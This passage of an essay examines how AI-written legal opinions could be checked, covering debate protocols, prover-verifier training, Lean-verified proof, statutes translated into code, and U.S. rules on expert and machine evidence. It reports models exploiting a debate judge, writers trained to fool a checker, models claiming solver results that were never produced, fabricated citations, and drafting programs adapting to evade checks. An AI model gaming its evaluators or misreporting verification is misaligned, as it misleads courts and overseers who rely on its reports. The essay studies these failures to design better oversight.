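A correct argument can also lose in this way. If each of 100 necessary steps is 99% likely to be true, the conclusion could still be almost certainly false, since a different step might fail in each possible case. The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that meet a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the probabilities of individual steps not greatly affect whether the conclusion holds. An argument from many separate pieces of evidence can meet this condition because its conclusion survives if one piece fails, but a long chain of necessary steps generally can't.

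Given this condition and some assumptions about the problems, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win. They also prove that an honest estimator, using roughly as much computation as a dishonest prover, can win against it on average, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol errs on the side of rejecting good arguments. The proofs concern idealized debaters. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly.

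### Writing for a weaker checker

Another approach is to train the model to write solutions whose errors are easy to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI compare this to courts publishing written opinions so that people can check their decisions.

They first trained a model on grade-school mathematics by rewarding only correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether the solutions were right.

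They then trained a writer and a much smaller checker in alternating rounds. In each round, the checker learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The writer was told to produce either a correct or an incorrect solution, and it earned a reward if it did so and the checker accepted the solution. The incorrect solutions were added to the checker's training for the next round. Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool. The writer, when told to be correct, became more accurate, and its solutions became easier for people to check. The researchers were surprised that writing for a small checker also helped human readers.

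The helpful model became more accurate during training, and people could still judge its solutions about as well as they could at the start, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this gap in accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that a model might avoid it by working out the answer in one text and writing a separate proof for the reader.

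Such a proof would help a reader decide whether the answer is right, but it wouldn't have to describe how the model found the answer, so this remedy doesn't address Ebrahimi Afrouzi's demand for the real grounds of a ruling. The checker's size also mattered. Training failed when the checker was extremely small, and a checker as large as the writer did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the writer could anticipate its mistakes.

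### What carries over to law

Courts already hear both sides, and these experiments give them good reason to keep doing so. The experiments also count against the simplest form of the Henry Test, in which a panel reads one persuasive opinion. Across these studies, judges with a single adviser, like that panel, did worse than judges who also heard an opponent. The test could be improved with little effort by having a second program write a short criticism of each opinion, with exact quotations, for the panel to read alongside the opinion before voting. On settled questions, the organizers could measure whether the criticism made the panel reject more of the wrong opinions.

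The debaters in most of these experiments were copies of the same model. Litigants are seldom so evenly matched, and the better advocate often sways AI judges. A developer can ensure that debaters are equal in training, but a court usually has to accept the advocates the parties bring.

Hard cases create a different problem for each remedy. Prover-verifier training, as Kirchner and colleagues ran it, needs known answers at every stage because the rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. Developers could get those answers from settled law but not from hard cases. Debate training can run without known answers because the judge's votes determine the rewards. But Kenton and colleagues could tell that the solver was exploiting the judge only because they had an answer key that the training did not use. If developers trained a legal model on hard cases alone, its approval could rise without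 anyone knowing whether its decisions were improving.

Developers could train and test a model on settled questions and hope that, if it stays accurate there, it will also argue honestly where no answer exists. Volokh's argument about disputed facts partly supports this. But the researchers at Google DeepMind warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one when there is no objective answer. A model could therefore be accurate on settled questions, such as limitation periods, and still win hard cases through the style of its arguments.

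Prover-estimator debate would at least reject fragile arguments in such cases. In training, rejecting an argument does little harm, because the model just gets no reward. But a court that rejects one side's argument usually decides for the other side, whose argument may be just as fragile. When the facts are disputed and neither side's case is strong enough, the burden of proof determines who loses. Courts have no equivalent rule for disputed questions of law, which they must answer one way or the other.

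## Machine-checked proof and law written as code

Debate and prover-verifier training help readers spot bad arguments, but someone still has to be convinced. In mathematics, a computer can now confirm that an argument is correct before anyone has read it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, and published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The next day, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct.

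Alpöge himself had not yet mastered all the mathematics in the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof extremely likely to be correct but said no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has rules closer to the persuasion standard. It requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

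### How a proof checker works

A proof in Lean is code that builds its conclusion from the premises, and the proof checker tests whether each step follows. The brooch opinion can serve as a small example because its logic is valid.

```
theorem dunn_wins
  (ColeFound ColeHasTitle DunnHasTitle : Prop)
  (finder_rule : ColeFound → ColeHasTitle)
  (sale_rule : ColeHasTitle → DunnHasTitle)
  (fact : ColeFound) : DunnHasTitle :=
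  sale_rule (finder_rule fact)
```

The second line names three propositions, and the next three lines give the premises, which are two rules and a fact. The arrow means "implies". The conclusion, that Ms Dunn has title, comes after the last single colon. The final line is the proof, which applies the finder rule to the fact that Mr Cole found the brooch, giving him title, and then the sale rule, which passes the title to Ms Dunn.

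Lean works out what the final line proves and checks that it matches the stated conclusion. If the proof skipped a step and read `sale_rule fact`, Lean would reject it, because the sale rule requires proof of Mr Cole's title and `fact` establishes only that he found the brooch.

The Riemann proof is far longer, but Lean checks it the same way. The result does not depend on how well the argument reads, who wrote it, or whether its conclusion is believable. Believability misled the students who judged arguments about cigarettes and addiction.

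### What mathematicians still had to trust

The checking program could have a bug. Lean's kernel, the part that decides whether a proof is correct, is small. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran the Riemann proof through several checkers. One took about 28 minutes and another just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Two of the checkers that the Lean community used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

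A proof can also assume what it is supposed to show. Anyone can add a line to a Lean file declaring the Riemann hypothesis an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and then "prove" the hypothesis in one step. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Sutherland found only the three standard ones that most of Mathlib uses.

The hardest thing to automate is confirming that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. A correct proof of a slightly different statement would not settle the hypothesis. It helped that *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib more than a year before anyone had a proof. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched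 Mathlib's statement.

People therefore still had to be convinced that the statement was the right one, but it was much shorter than the proof. It takes only a few lines, plus the library's definition of the function it describes, and specialists could examine both without knowing how the proof would work.

### A legal opinion in the same form

For a legal opinion to meet this standard, someone would have to write its premises as formal statements and derive the result from them by fixed rules. People would then have to confirm that every premise correctly states the law or an established fact, and that the formal version means the same as the original wording.

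Law would leave far more to confirm than mathematics does. The Riemann proof rests on three axioms that thousands of other proofs share, while each legal opinion depends on its own statutes, holdings and findings of fact. The brooch opinion has only three premises, and one of them is false. Lean still accepts the argument because it takes `finder_rule` as given and cannot check it against what the Court of King's Bench decided in 1722.

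Still, the formal version makes the mistake easier to find. The false rule has its own line, without the sympathy for Ms Reed or the story of the chimney sweep's boy. A reader who has to approve that line has an obvious reason to read *Armory v Delamirie*.

Exceptions are another difficulty. In mathematics, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows after more are added. In law, a new fact can reverse the conclusion. An owner can recover a brooch from a buyer, for example, but not if the buyer bought it honestly nine years ago. A formal language for law therefore has to let new information overturn an earlier conclusion.

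### From the British Nationality Act to Catala

Programmers have been writing statutes as code for decades. In a well-known early example from 1986, Marek Sergot and five colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language for stating facts and rules and asking what follows from them (cited in Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*).

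The Act suited this treatment because much of it consists of conditions. A person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect is a British citizen if either parent was a British citizen or settled in the country at the time of the birth. A program can apply that rule once someone enters the facts about the birth and the parents. But the Act also requires people who apply for naturalization to be "of good character", and the program's user has to decide whether an applicant meets that condition.

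Catala is a newer programming language for statutes. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (*Catala*, 2021) based its structure on the way legislators usually write, with a general rule first and exceptions afterward. A programmer enters the general rule and marks each exception as overriding it. If two definitions apply to the same case and nothing indicates which one prevails, the program stops with an error, because either the programmer or the legislature has made a mistake.

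Catala also puts each paragraph of the statute directly above its translation into code, so a lawyer can compare them. Merigoux and colleagues found that in French agencies, lawyers usually write a description of the law and programmers work from that description, often without returning to the statute. When the researchers translated the rules for French family benefits into Catala, they found a bug in the government's official software.

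They limit their claims to what they call computational law, which covers areas such as taxes, pensions and benefits, where applying the rules normally requires little interpretation. Even there, a programmer translating a statute into code has to decide things the text leaves open. If the statute requires "two years", the programmer has to decide how many days that is. If it requires someone to have owned and used a house for two years, the programmer must also decide whether the two periods have to overlap.

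### Language models as translators

Translating statutes into code by hand takes a lawyer and a programmer a long time, so several research groups have had language models write the code. The code is then run by a solver, a program that works out what follows from formal statements. The solver derives its answer correctly from the code, but if the code mistranslates the statute, the answer may not follow from the statute and the facts.

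Jurayj and colleagues tested this on 100 invented American tax cases, counting an answer as right only if it matched the correct tax to the dollar. They compared models that calculated the tax directly with models that wrote a Prolog program to calculate it. If the program failed to run properly within ten seconds, the system gave no answer.

| Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
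| o3 calculates the tax itself | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 translates the statute and the facts | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5 calculates the tax itself | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 translates the statute and the facts | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 translates only the facts, using a statute translated by people | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 does the same, but answers only if its own calculation agrees | 47 | 0 | 53 |

Both o3 and GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers with translation, though GPT-5 also gave fewer right answers when it had to translate the statute itself. When people had translated the statute, any remaining errors presumably came from the model's translation of the facts. The last method made no mistakes in 47 answers, but its true error rate could still be up to about 6%.

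Whether avoiding the errors is worth losing half the answers depends on what happens to the unanswered cases. Jurayj and colleagues assumed that a professional would handle each one for $270, the average cost of an American tax return. Including that fee and the cost of mistakes, the average cost per case was $15.78 for GPT-5 with the human-translated statute and $6,432 for o3 calculating the tax itself. A court could similarly pass unanswered cases to a human judge. Error rates would probably be higher on real tax law, because the test's creators had edited the statute to remove ambiguities.

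Solvers also help when the law changes. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, altered numbers in the same tax rules and asked models whether statements about each case were correct. GPT-5's accuracy on questions involving calculation fell from 98% to 85% when it answered directly. It stayed at 95% when GPT-5 translated the facts and a solver applied the new rules. When both the rules and the cases were changed, accuracy fell to 73% for direct answers but stayed at 95% with the solver.

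Part of the fall to 73% may reflect harder questions, since the wrong amounts in the new cases differed from the right ones by only 1% to 5%. But many models had probably seen the original test during training, so their scores on it were likely too high. GPT-5's perfect score in the car-accident experiment raised the same worry.

The advantage disappeared on questions that involved no calculation, such as whether one person is another's dependent. GPT-5 got 90% of these right on its own and 81% with the solver. Kordjamshidi and colleagues suggest that the reasoning was simple enough for models to do well without a solver. In that case, translation adds chances for error without much benefit.

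### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Real contracts are harder to translate than simplified tax rules. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, gave five models passages from confidentiality agreements and asked whether a statement followed from the passage, contradicted it or neither. The models translated the text into logic, and a solver called Z3 computed the answers from it. The answers were wrong 25.5% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 39.7% with GPT-OSS-120B, and more than half the time with the other three models. Always answering "neither" would have been wrong 52% of the time.

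Some of the errors came from premises that the models added and that were not in the original passages. One passage required each party to return materials on request, but the model's translation also included rules about permissions and about duties that survive the agreement.

Another problem is that lawyers rely on assumptions they seldom state. One agreement covered all information disclosed, whatever its form. A lawyer would naturally conclude that this includes spoken information, but that conclusion does not follow under Wang and colleagues' strict definition, because the passage never identifies speech as a form of disclosure. Applying this definition to an existing set of examples changed 71 of them from "follows" to "neither". Two people who labeled the examples agreed only 81% of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether a conclusion needed an extra assumption.

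Wang and colleagues also found models reporting results that the solver had not produced. They asked each model to predict the solver's answer, then ran the solver themselves. In 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, the model reported a definite answer when the solver's result was "neither". The highest figure drops to 29% when programs that never ran properly are excluded. Claude's reported answers were right more often than the solver's real ones, 83% against 74.5%, so many of them were good guesses. But a judge would be misled if told that a formal check had confirmed them.

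Courts can avoid this problem by running the solver themselves. Dozens of people similarly compiled the Riemann proof's files on their own computers, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

Several designs try to reveal missing assumptions. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes an extension of Catala that reports a conflict when a statute is ambiguous and an empty result when it has a gap. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) describes a system for criminal cases in which one AI agent argues for the prosecution and another for the defense, and the solver identifies any facts that conflict between them. Wang and colleagues suggest having the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change its answer, so a lawyer can decide whether to accept them.

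### Two years in a house

A solver can settle some questions under an American tax rule but not others. Section 121 of the Internal Revenue Code lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from their income if they owned the home, and used it as their principal residence, for at least two of the five years before the sale. The regulation, in eCFR's *Exclusion of gain from sale or exchange of a principal residence*, accepts 730 days as two years and counts "short temporary absences" as use.

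Let O be the days of ownership within the five years, L the days the seller lived in the home as a principal residence, and T the days of short temporary absence. For a single seller who has not used the exclusion in the previous two years, the rule is roughly:

use = L + T

excluded gain = the smaller of the gain and $250,000, if O ≥ 730 and use ≥ 730; otherwise $0

Suppose Ms Lane buys a house, moves in on March 1, 2023, and lives there without a break until she sells it on June 1, 2025, for a gain of $180,000. She has owned and used it for 823 days. To check that she can exclude the whole gain, the solver adds the opposite claim to the premises and looks for any way they could all be true. There is none, so the conclusion follows.

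Now suppose she spent 181 days of that time, from September 1, 2024 to March 1, 2025, caring for her father in another state. That may or may not count as a short temporary absence.

| Ms Lane's absence | Days lived in the house | Days of use | Gain excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 823 | 823 | $180,000 |
| Six months, counted as use | 642 | 823 | $180,000 |
| Six months, not counted as use | 642 | 642 | $0 |

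Once someone specifies whether the absence counts, the solver confirms the corresponding row. Until then, the premises are consistent with either result, so the solver confirms neither. At a tax rate of 15%, $27,000 depends on that input.

The regulation's examples don't settle the question. A homeowner's two-month summer vacations count as use, but a professor's one-year sabbatical abroad does not. An opinion for Ms Lane could stress that she was away for only half as long as the professor. An opinion against her could point out that the regulation mentions vacations and other seasonal absences, and that six months of caring for a parent is neither. The case against her looks somewhat stronger, but each opinion would have true premises about the regulation and a valid calculation.

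A programmer could get an automatic answer by writing that absences of up to 90 days count and longer ones don't, but that would be a new legal rule. When the Treasury Department was drafting the regulation, people asked it to set a maximum length for a short absence. It refused, according to the Federal Register (2002), because whether an absence is short depends on the facts and circumstances of each case.

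Merigoux and colleagues also use section 121 as their example. The inputs to their code include the periods when the property was used as a principal residence, so whoever enters the dates has to decide first whether any absence counts. The program then produces an exact figure, with nothing to indicate that it depended on a judgment.

The translation above also omits the rule that sellers who miss the two-year test can still exclude a smaller amount if they sold because of their health, a new job or unforeseen circumstances. If Ms Lane sold for one of these reasons, the $0 in the last row is wrong. The solver can't detect the error, because the missing rule is not among its premises. A tax lawyer who compared the formula with the whole statute would see it quickly.

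### Which parts of an ordinary opinion can be checked

Courts don't have to turn a whole opinion into code to check parts of it. The table lists the parts from easiest to hardest.

| Part of the opinion | How to check it | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Look it up in an official database | Nothing |
| The quotation matches | Compare it with the official text | Whether missing context changes its meaning |
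| The authority supports the point | Read the relevant passage and the text around it | Whether it means what the opinion claims |
| The record supports the facts | Find the testimony or document | Whether to believe it, and whether other evidence contradicts it |
| The conclusion follows | Translate the premises and run a solver | Whether the translation is faithful and complete |
| The weighing of reasons is right | No independent check in a hard case | Which reasons matter more |

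A simple lookup would catch the invented cases that have appeared in real rulings. AI checkers struggled with altered quotations in briefs, but ordinary software can compare a quotation word for word with the official text if the court has it.

The brooch opinion fails at the third check. Software can find *Armory v Delamirie* and display the passage about the rightful owner, but someone must still read it and decide whether it contradicts the opinion. That person has to be persuaded, but on a much narrower question than in a Henry Test. They compare one sentence of the opinion with one passage of a law report, and they know what would make the sentence wrong. An AI system could do this too if it first proved reliable on a set of precedents that testers had deliberately misdescribed.

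The same software can confirm that a witness said what an opinion reports, but not that the witness was telling the truth or that the record holds no contrary evidence. The last of these was the problem with the agent that searched the public comments on environmental reviews.

Checking that a conclusion follows would be almost automatic if the premises were already in formal language. This check comes late in the table because translating into formal language is so unreliable, and because many opinions argue by analogy. A judge might compare Ms Lane's absence with the professor's sabbatical. To turn that comparison into a formal rule, the judge has to specify which similarities count, and that is most of what the parties disagree about.

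In a hard case, the last part depends on persuading a human, or on an AI system that someone trusts for other reasons. If two lawyers disagree about whether six months with a sick parent is a short absence, neither a database nor a solver can show which of them is right.

### The value of partial checks

Many unsound opinions go wrong in the easy parts, so these checks are useful even if, as skeptics could object, they leave the important part untouched. The brooch opinion goes wrong there, and so did the model that accepted a fabricated holding in the TikTok case. Catching such errors also makes readers' approval more informative, even if the readers get no better at judging opinions.

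In the earlier example of 1,000 opinions, an accepted opinion had an 82% chance of being sound if readers accepted 80% of the unsound ones. Suppose automatic and narrow human checks remove 120 of the 200 unsound opinions before the readers see them, without rejecting any sound ones. The readers now accept 720 sound opinions and 64 unsound ones, so the chance that an accepted opinion is sound rises to 92%. Without the checks, readers would have to cut their acceptance of unsound opinions from 80% to about 30% to achieve the same result.

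Wang and colleagues warn that people may trust a formal result too much and forget that it depends on the translation. Readers who know that an opinion has passed several checks might well read the rest less carefully. But in this example, the checks would be worthwhile even if readers stopped noticing errors altogether. They would accept all 80 of the remaining unsound opinions, but an accepted opinion would still have a 90% chance of being sound.

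The more serious risk is that programs adapt to the checks. A program that writes 500 drafts and discards those that fail will misdescribe few precedents, but it may select drafts that omit an awkward fact or give a weak reason too much weight, since those errors pass the checks and can still persuade readers. Checks that removed 120 of 200 unsound opinions in the first year might remove far fewer in the third. A court would have to keep testing the opinions that pass against cases with known answers, including cases written after the program's training, to find out how many errors the checks miss.

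## How courts decide which expert opinions to hear

American courts have faced a version of this choice for a century, because they have to decide which human experts a jury may hear. Jurors usually can't assess an expert's method, and a confident witness with good credentials can persuade them of something false. The trial judge therefore decides first whether to admit the evidence, which means letting the jury hear it. Judges at first relied on what other experts accepted, but federal judges and those in most states now have to look for evidence that the method works.

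### General acceptance

In the early 1920s, a man on trial for murder in Washington, D.C., wanted to call a scientist who had given him a lie detector test. The test relied on the theory that a person's systolic blood pressure rises in a distinctive curve during a lie. The trial judge refused to hear the scientist, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Frye v. United States* (1923). It held that the principle behind expert evidence must have gained "general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs", and that the blood-pressure test did not yet have that standing among "physiological and psychological authorities".

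Under both the Frye test and the persuasion standard, the court relies on the approval of qualified people. Under Frye, experts approve a method, often after years of seeing others use and criticize it, whereas the panel in a Henry Test approves opinions it has just read. Frye is more demanding, but a whole field can still accept a method that nobody has properly tested.

### Error rates and the expert's say-so

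The Supreme Court replaced Frye in federal courts with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. Under Daubert, the trial judge must ensure that scientific evidence is both relevant and reliable. The Court suggested five factors to consider, only one of which was general acceptance. The right-hand column applies the five factors to an imaginary AI system that estimates what a business is worth.

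| Daubert factor | What a judge could ask about the AI system |
|---|---|
| Testing | Has anyone compared its estimates with later sale prices? |
| Error rate | How often was it wrong, and by how much? |
| Peer review and publication | Have outsiders examined the system and its tests? |
| Standards for using the method | Did the operator use a fixed version and fixed instructions, and keep a record? |
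| General acceptance | Do valuation specialists rely on it? |

The factors are a guide, and judges can weigh them differently. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to all experts, including engineers and accountants.

A good method can still be a poor basis for a particular conclusion. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed PCBs, toxic chemicals that had contaminated the transformer fluid he worked with. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected them with massive, concentrated doses. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different type of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. In two, the researchers did not suggest that PCBs caused lung cancer. The third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also swallowed toxic rice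 oil.

Joiner argued that animal studies were a legitimate method and that under Daubert a judge should not evaluate the conclusions drawn from them. The Court replied that the issue was whether these studies supported these opinions. A judge does not have to admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning the expert's say-so. A judge may also exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022) describes the line about the analytical gap as one of the most quoted in this area of law.

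This checks the step from premises to conclusion, so an AI opinion could fail even if it cites four real studies and describes each one accurately. But Joiner also requires appeal courts to defer to the trial judge, so two judges can rule differently on the same expert and both rulings can stand. *From Barefoot to Daubert to Joiner* criticizes the Court for never discussing whether its choices were wise, and for announcing the result in Joiner as an ipse dixit of its own.

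### What went wrong with hair comparison

For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects, looking at features such as color, thickness and pigment pattern. Courts routinely admitted the results, and the FBI trained several hundred state and local examiners in the method. But nobody had measured how common each combination of features was, so an examiner who found two hairs indistinguishable could not say how many other people's hair would also match.

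DNA testing eventually made it possible to check examiners' conclusions about hairs. In 2002, the FBI scientists Max Houck and Bruce Budowle published a study comparing microscopic results with mitochondrial DNA tests on the same hairs. Examiners had associated two hairs in 80 cases, and the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people in 9 of them, or about 11%. With a sample of 80, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 20%. Relatives on the mother's side share mitochondrial DNA, so the test could also have missed a few false matches.

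Even with an 11% error rate, a match would be some evidence, but juries heard much stronger claims. In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department began reviewing old testimony with the Innocence Project and an association of defense lawyers. By April 2015 they had reviewed 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had helped the prosecution, and they found scientifically unsupportable statements in 257 of them (96%). Twenty-six of the 28 examiners had made such statements in testimony or reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and 33 of those cases contained errors.

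Some examiners had implied that a hair could have come from only one person. Others gave odds that no data supported, or cited how many hairs they had examined in their careers as if that showed how rare a match was. The review covered only what the examiners said, so it did not establish that 257 people were innocent. Santae Tribble, however, was innocent. A Washington jury convicted him of murder in 1980, after FBI testimony linked him to a hair in a stocking mask and the prosecutor suggested that the odds of it being someone else's might be one in ten million. In 2012, after he had spent 28 years in prison, DNA tests showed that one of the 13 hairs from the mask came from a dog and none were his.

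The local courts in Washington still used the Frye test when they tried Tribble, and hair comparison easily passed it. The examiners had learned from the same teachers, so their agreement added little evidence that they were right. They didn't learn from their mistakes either, because a false match usually ended in a conviction, which seemed to confirm the match.

Judges did not consistently enforce Daubert. They were supposed to ask about error rates, but they continued to admit hair comparison after 1993, and in 2009 the National Research Council reported that courts had been largely ineffective at dealing with weak forensic science.

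The concern about forensic evidence led to a change in Rule 702, the federal rule on expert witnesses. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a White House advisory project on forensic science, asked whether the rules committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse to attach a long note about forensic testimony. The committee's reporter said no, because notes may only explain real changes. The amendment that took effect in December 2023 made two changes, according to Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*. The party offering an expert must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements, a question many judges had been leaving to the jury. The opinion must also reflect a reliable application of the method to the facts. According to the accompanying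 note, quoted in JD Supra's *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*, forensic experts should avoid claiming "absolute or one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective.

### The defense of Frye

Several states, including New York and Illinois, still use general acceptance, and a good argument for it is that judges are poor at assessing science. When the Supreme Court sent Daubert back to the Ninth Circuit, Judge Alex Kozinski described himself and his colleagues as "largely untrained in science" and no match for the witnesses they had to evaluate. In a 2001 survey of 400 state judges by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues, only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, the idea behind Daubert's testing factor, and about as few understood error rates. Most understood general acceptance. In an experiment reported in 2000, Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff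 gave Florida judges a description of a psychological study, sometimes with a serious flaw such as a missing control group. The flaws made no significant difference to whether the judges would admit the study.

It is sensible for a judge who can't tell a good study from a bad one to ask people who can. The law professor Edward Cheng goes further in *The Consensus Rule* (2022). He proposes that judges and juries decide only what the relevant expert community believes about a scientific claim, not whether the claim is true.

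I would not expect a trial judge to assess a drug better than the consensus of epidemiologists. But epidemiologists test each other's claims against data, and hair examiners mostly did not. How well the Frye test works therefore depends heavily on which experts the court counts as the field. In 1923 the court looked to physiologists and psychologists, who had no stake in the lie detector, rather than to the people who operated it. If later courts had asked geneticists and statisticians about hair comparison, the test might have worked much better.

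Approval by accountants or lawyers who use an AI system to save time is weak evidence that the system is reliable, much weaker than approval by specialists who have compared its results with known answers. Courts can also exclude AI evidence under Frye. In *State v. Puloka* (2024), a Washington state judge excluded a video that a defense expert had enhanced with AI software because forensic video analysts did not generally accept the technique.

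### Machine output with no expert behind it

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it may not apply when no expert testifies. For example, a police officer might run a facial recognition program and report the match without knowing how the program works. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the federal committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The version published in August 2025 applied to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert witness. Where Rule 702 would cover the same conclusion from a human witness, the judge could admit the machine's output only if it met that rule's four requirements: it helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The proposed rule exempted simple instruments such as thermometers.

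The committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department opposed. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. Most commenters thought that "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice feared that routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage would have to meet the higher standard, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that only rich litigants could afford the technical experts.

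Critics also disagreed about whether the rule was needed. A witness in the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* searched the case law and found no case where someone tried to use a generative AI system's conclusions as evidence without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that unexplained AI evidence was already reaching courts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because the witness's finding does not cover facial recognition, which is not generative AI, and many trial rulings never appear in searchable case law.

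The most interesting objection was that the rule would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence, and other critics feared that it would invite parties to replace experts with software. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered in a comment quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this". Roth seems right, but a party that can meet the requirements with paperwork still gains something by not calling a witness whom the other side could question.

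The committee's revised draft of May 2026 deals with part of this. It covers "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft note also lists what judges should consider:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
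- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opponent has received enough information about how it works

Under the note, judges would exclude a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached it. The party offering the output could still get it admitted by having an expert explain how the system was trained and show that its error rate is low. A good record on questions with known answers could therefore make up for the lack of an explanation. Volokh would also use such a record to test an AI's fact-finding. A persuasive explanation written by the system would count for little under the note unless someone had shown that the system was reliable.

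The revised draft has not become law. In May, the committee decided not to publish it and to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that, as of May, any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that speakers at panels in Boston on October 15 had trouble distinguishing AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

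Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt would instead extend the hearsay rule to AI statements, in an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026). The rule generally bars witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Under Bellin's proposal, a police officer could not simply testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit. The rule's existing exceptions would help judges decide which AI statements to admit. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the rule's remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

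An Ontario committee has proposed going further, with rules that would make parties disclose the AI system they used, its training methods and their prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026).

### Experts who used AI

Courts have already dealt with human experts who relied on AI. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York dispute over a family trust, a damages expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check his calculations but could not remember his prompts or explain how Copilot worked. The judge used three court computers to ask Copilot what $250,000 in a particular fund would have grown to, and got three slightly different answers, all around $950,000, although a calculation from fixed historical prices should not vary at all. The judge rejected the expert's figures, partly for reasons unrelated to AI, and ruled that lawyers must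 disclose AI-generated evidence in advance so that the court can hold a Frye hearing on it.

In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), Minnesota's attorney general defended a state law against election deepfakes with an expert declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. Hancock had drafted it with help from GPT-4o, and it cited two articles that don't exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. He said he had left placeholders for citations, which the model apparently filled in, and he stood by the substance. The federal judge found this explanation plausible but excluded the declaration, writing that the false citations shattered Hancock's credibility.

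The court reasonably treated the citations as evidence that Hancock had not checked his own work, but it never decided whether his conclusions were wrong. A similar declaration with real citations and worse reasoning might therefore have been admitted.

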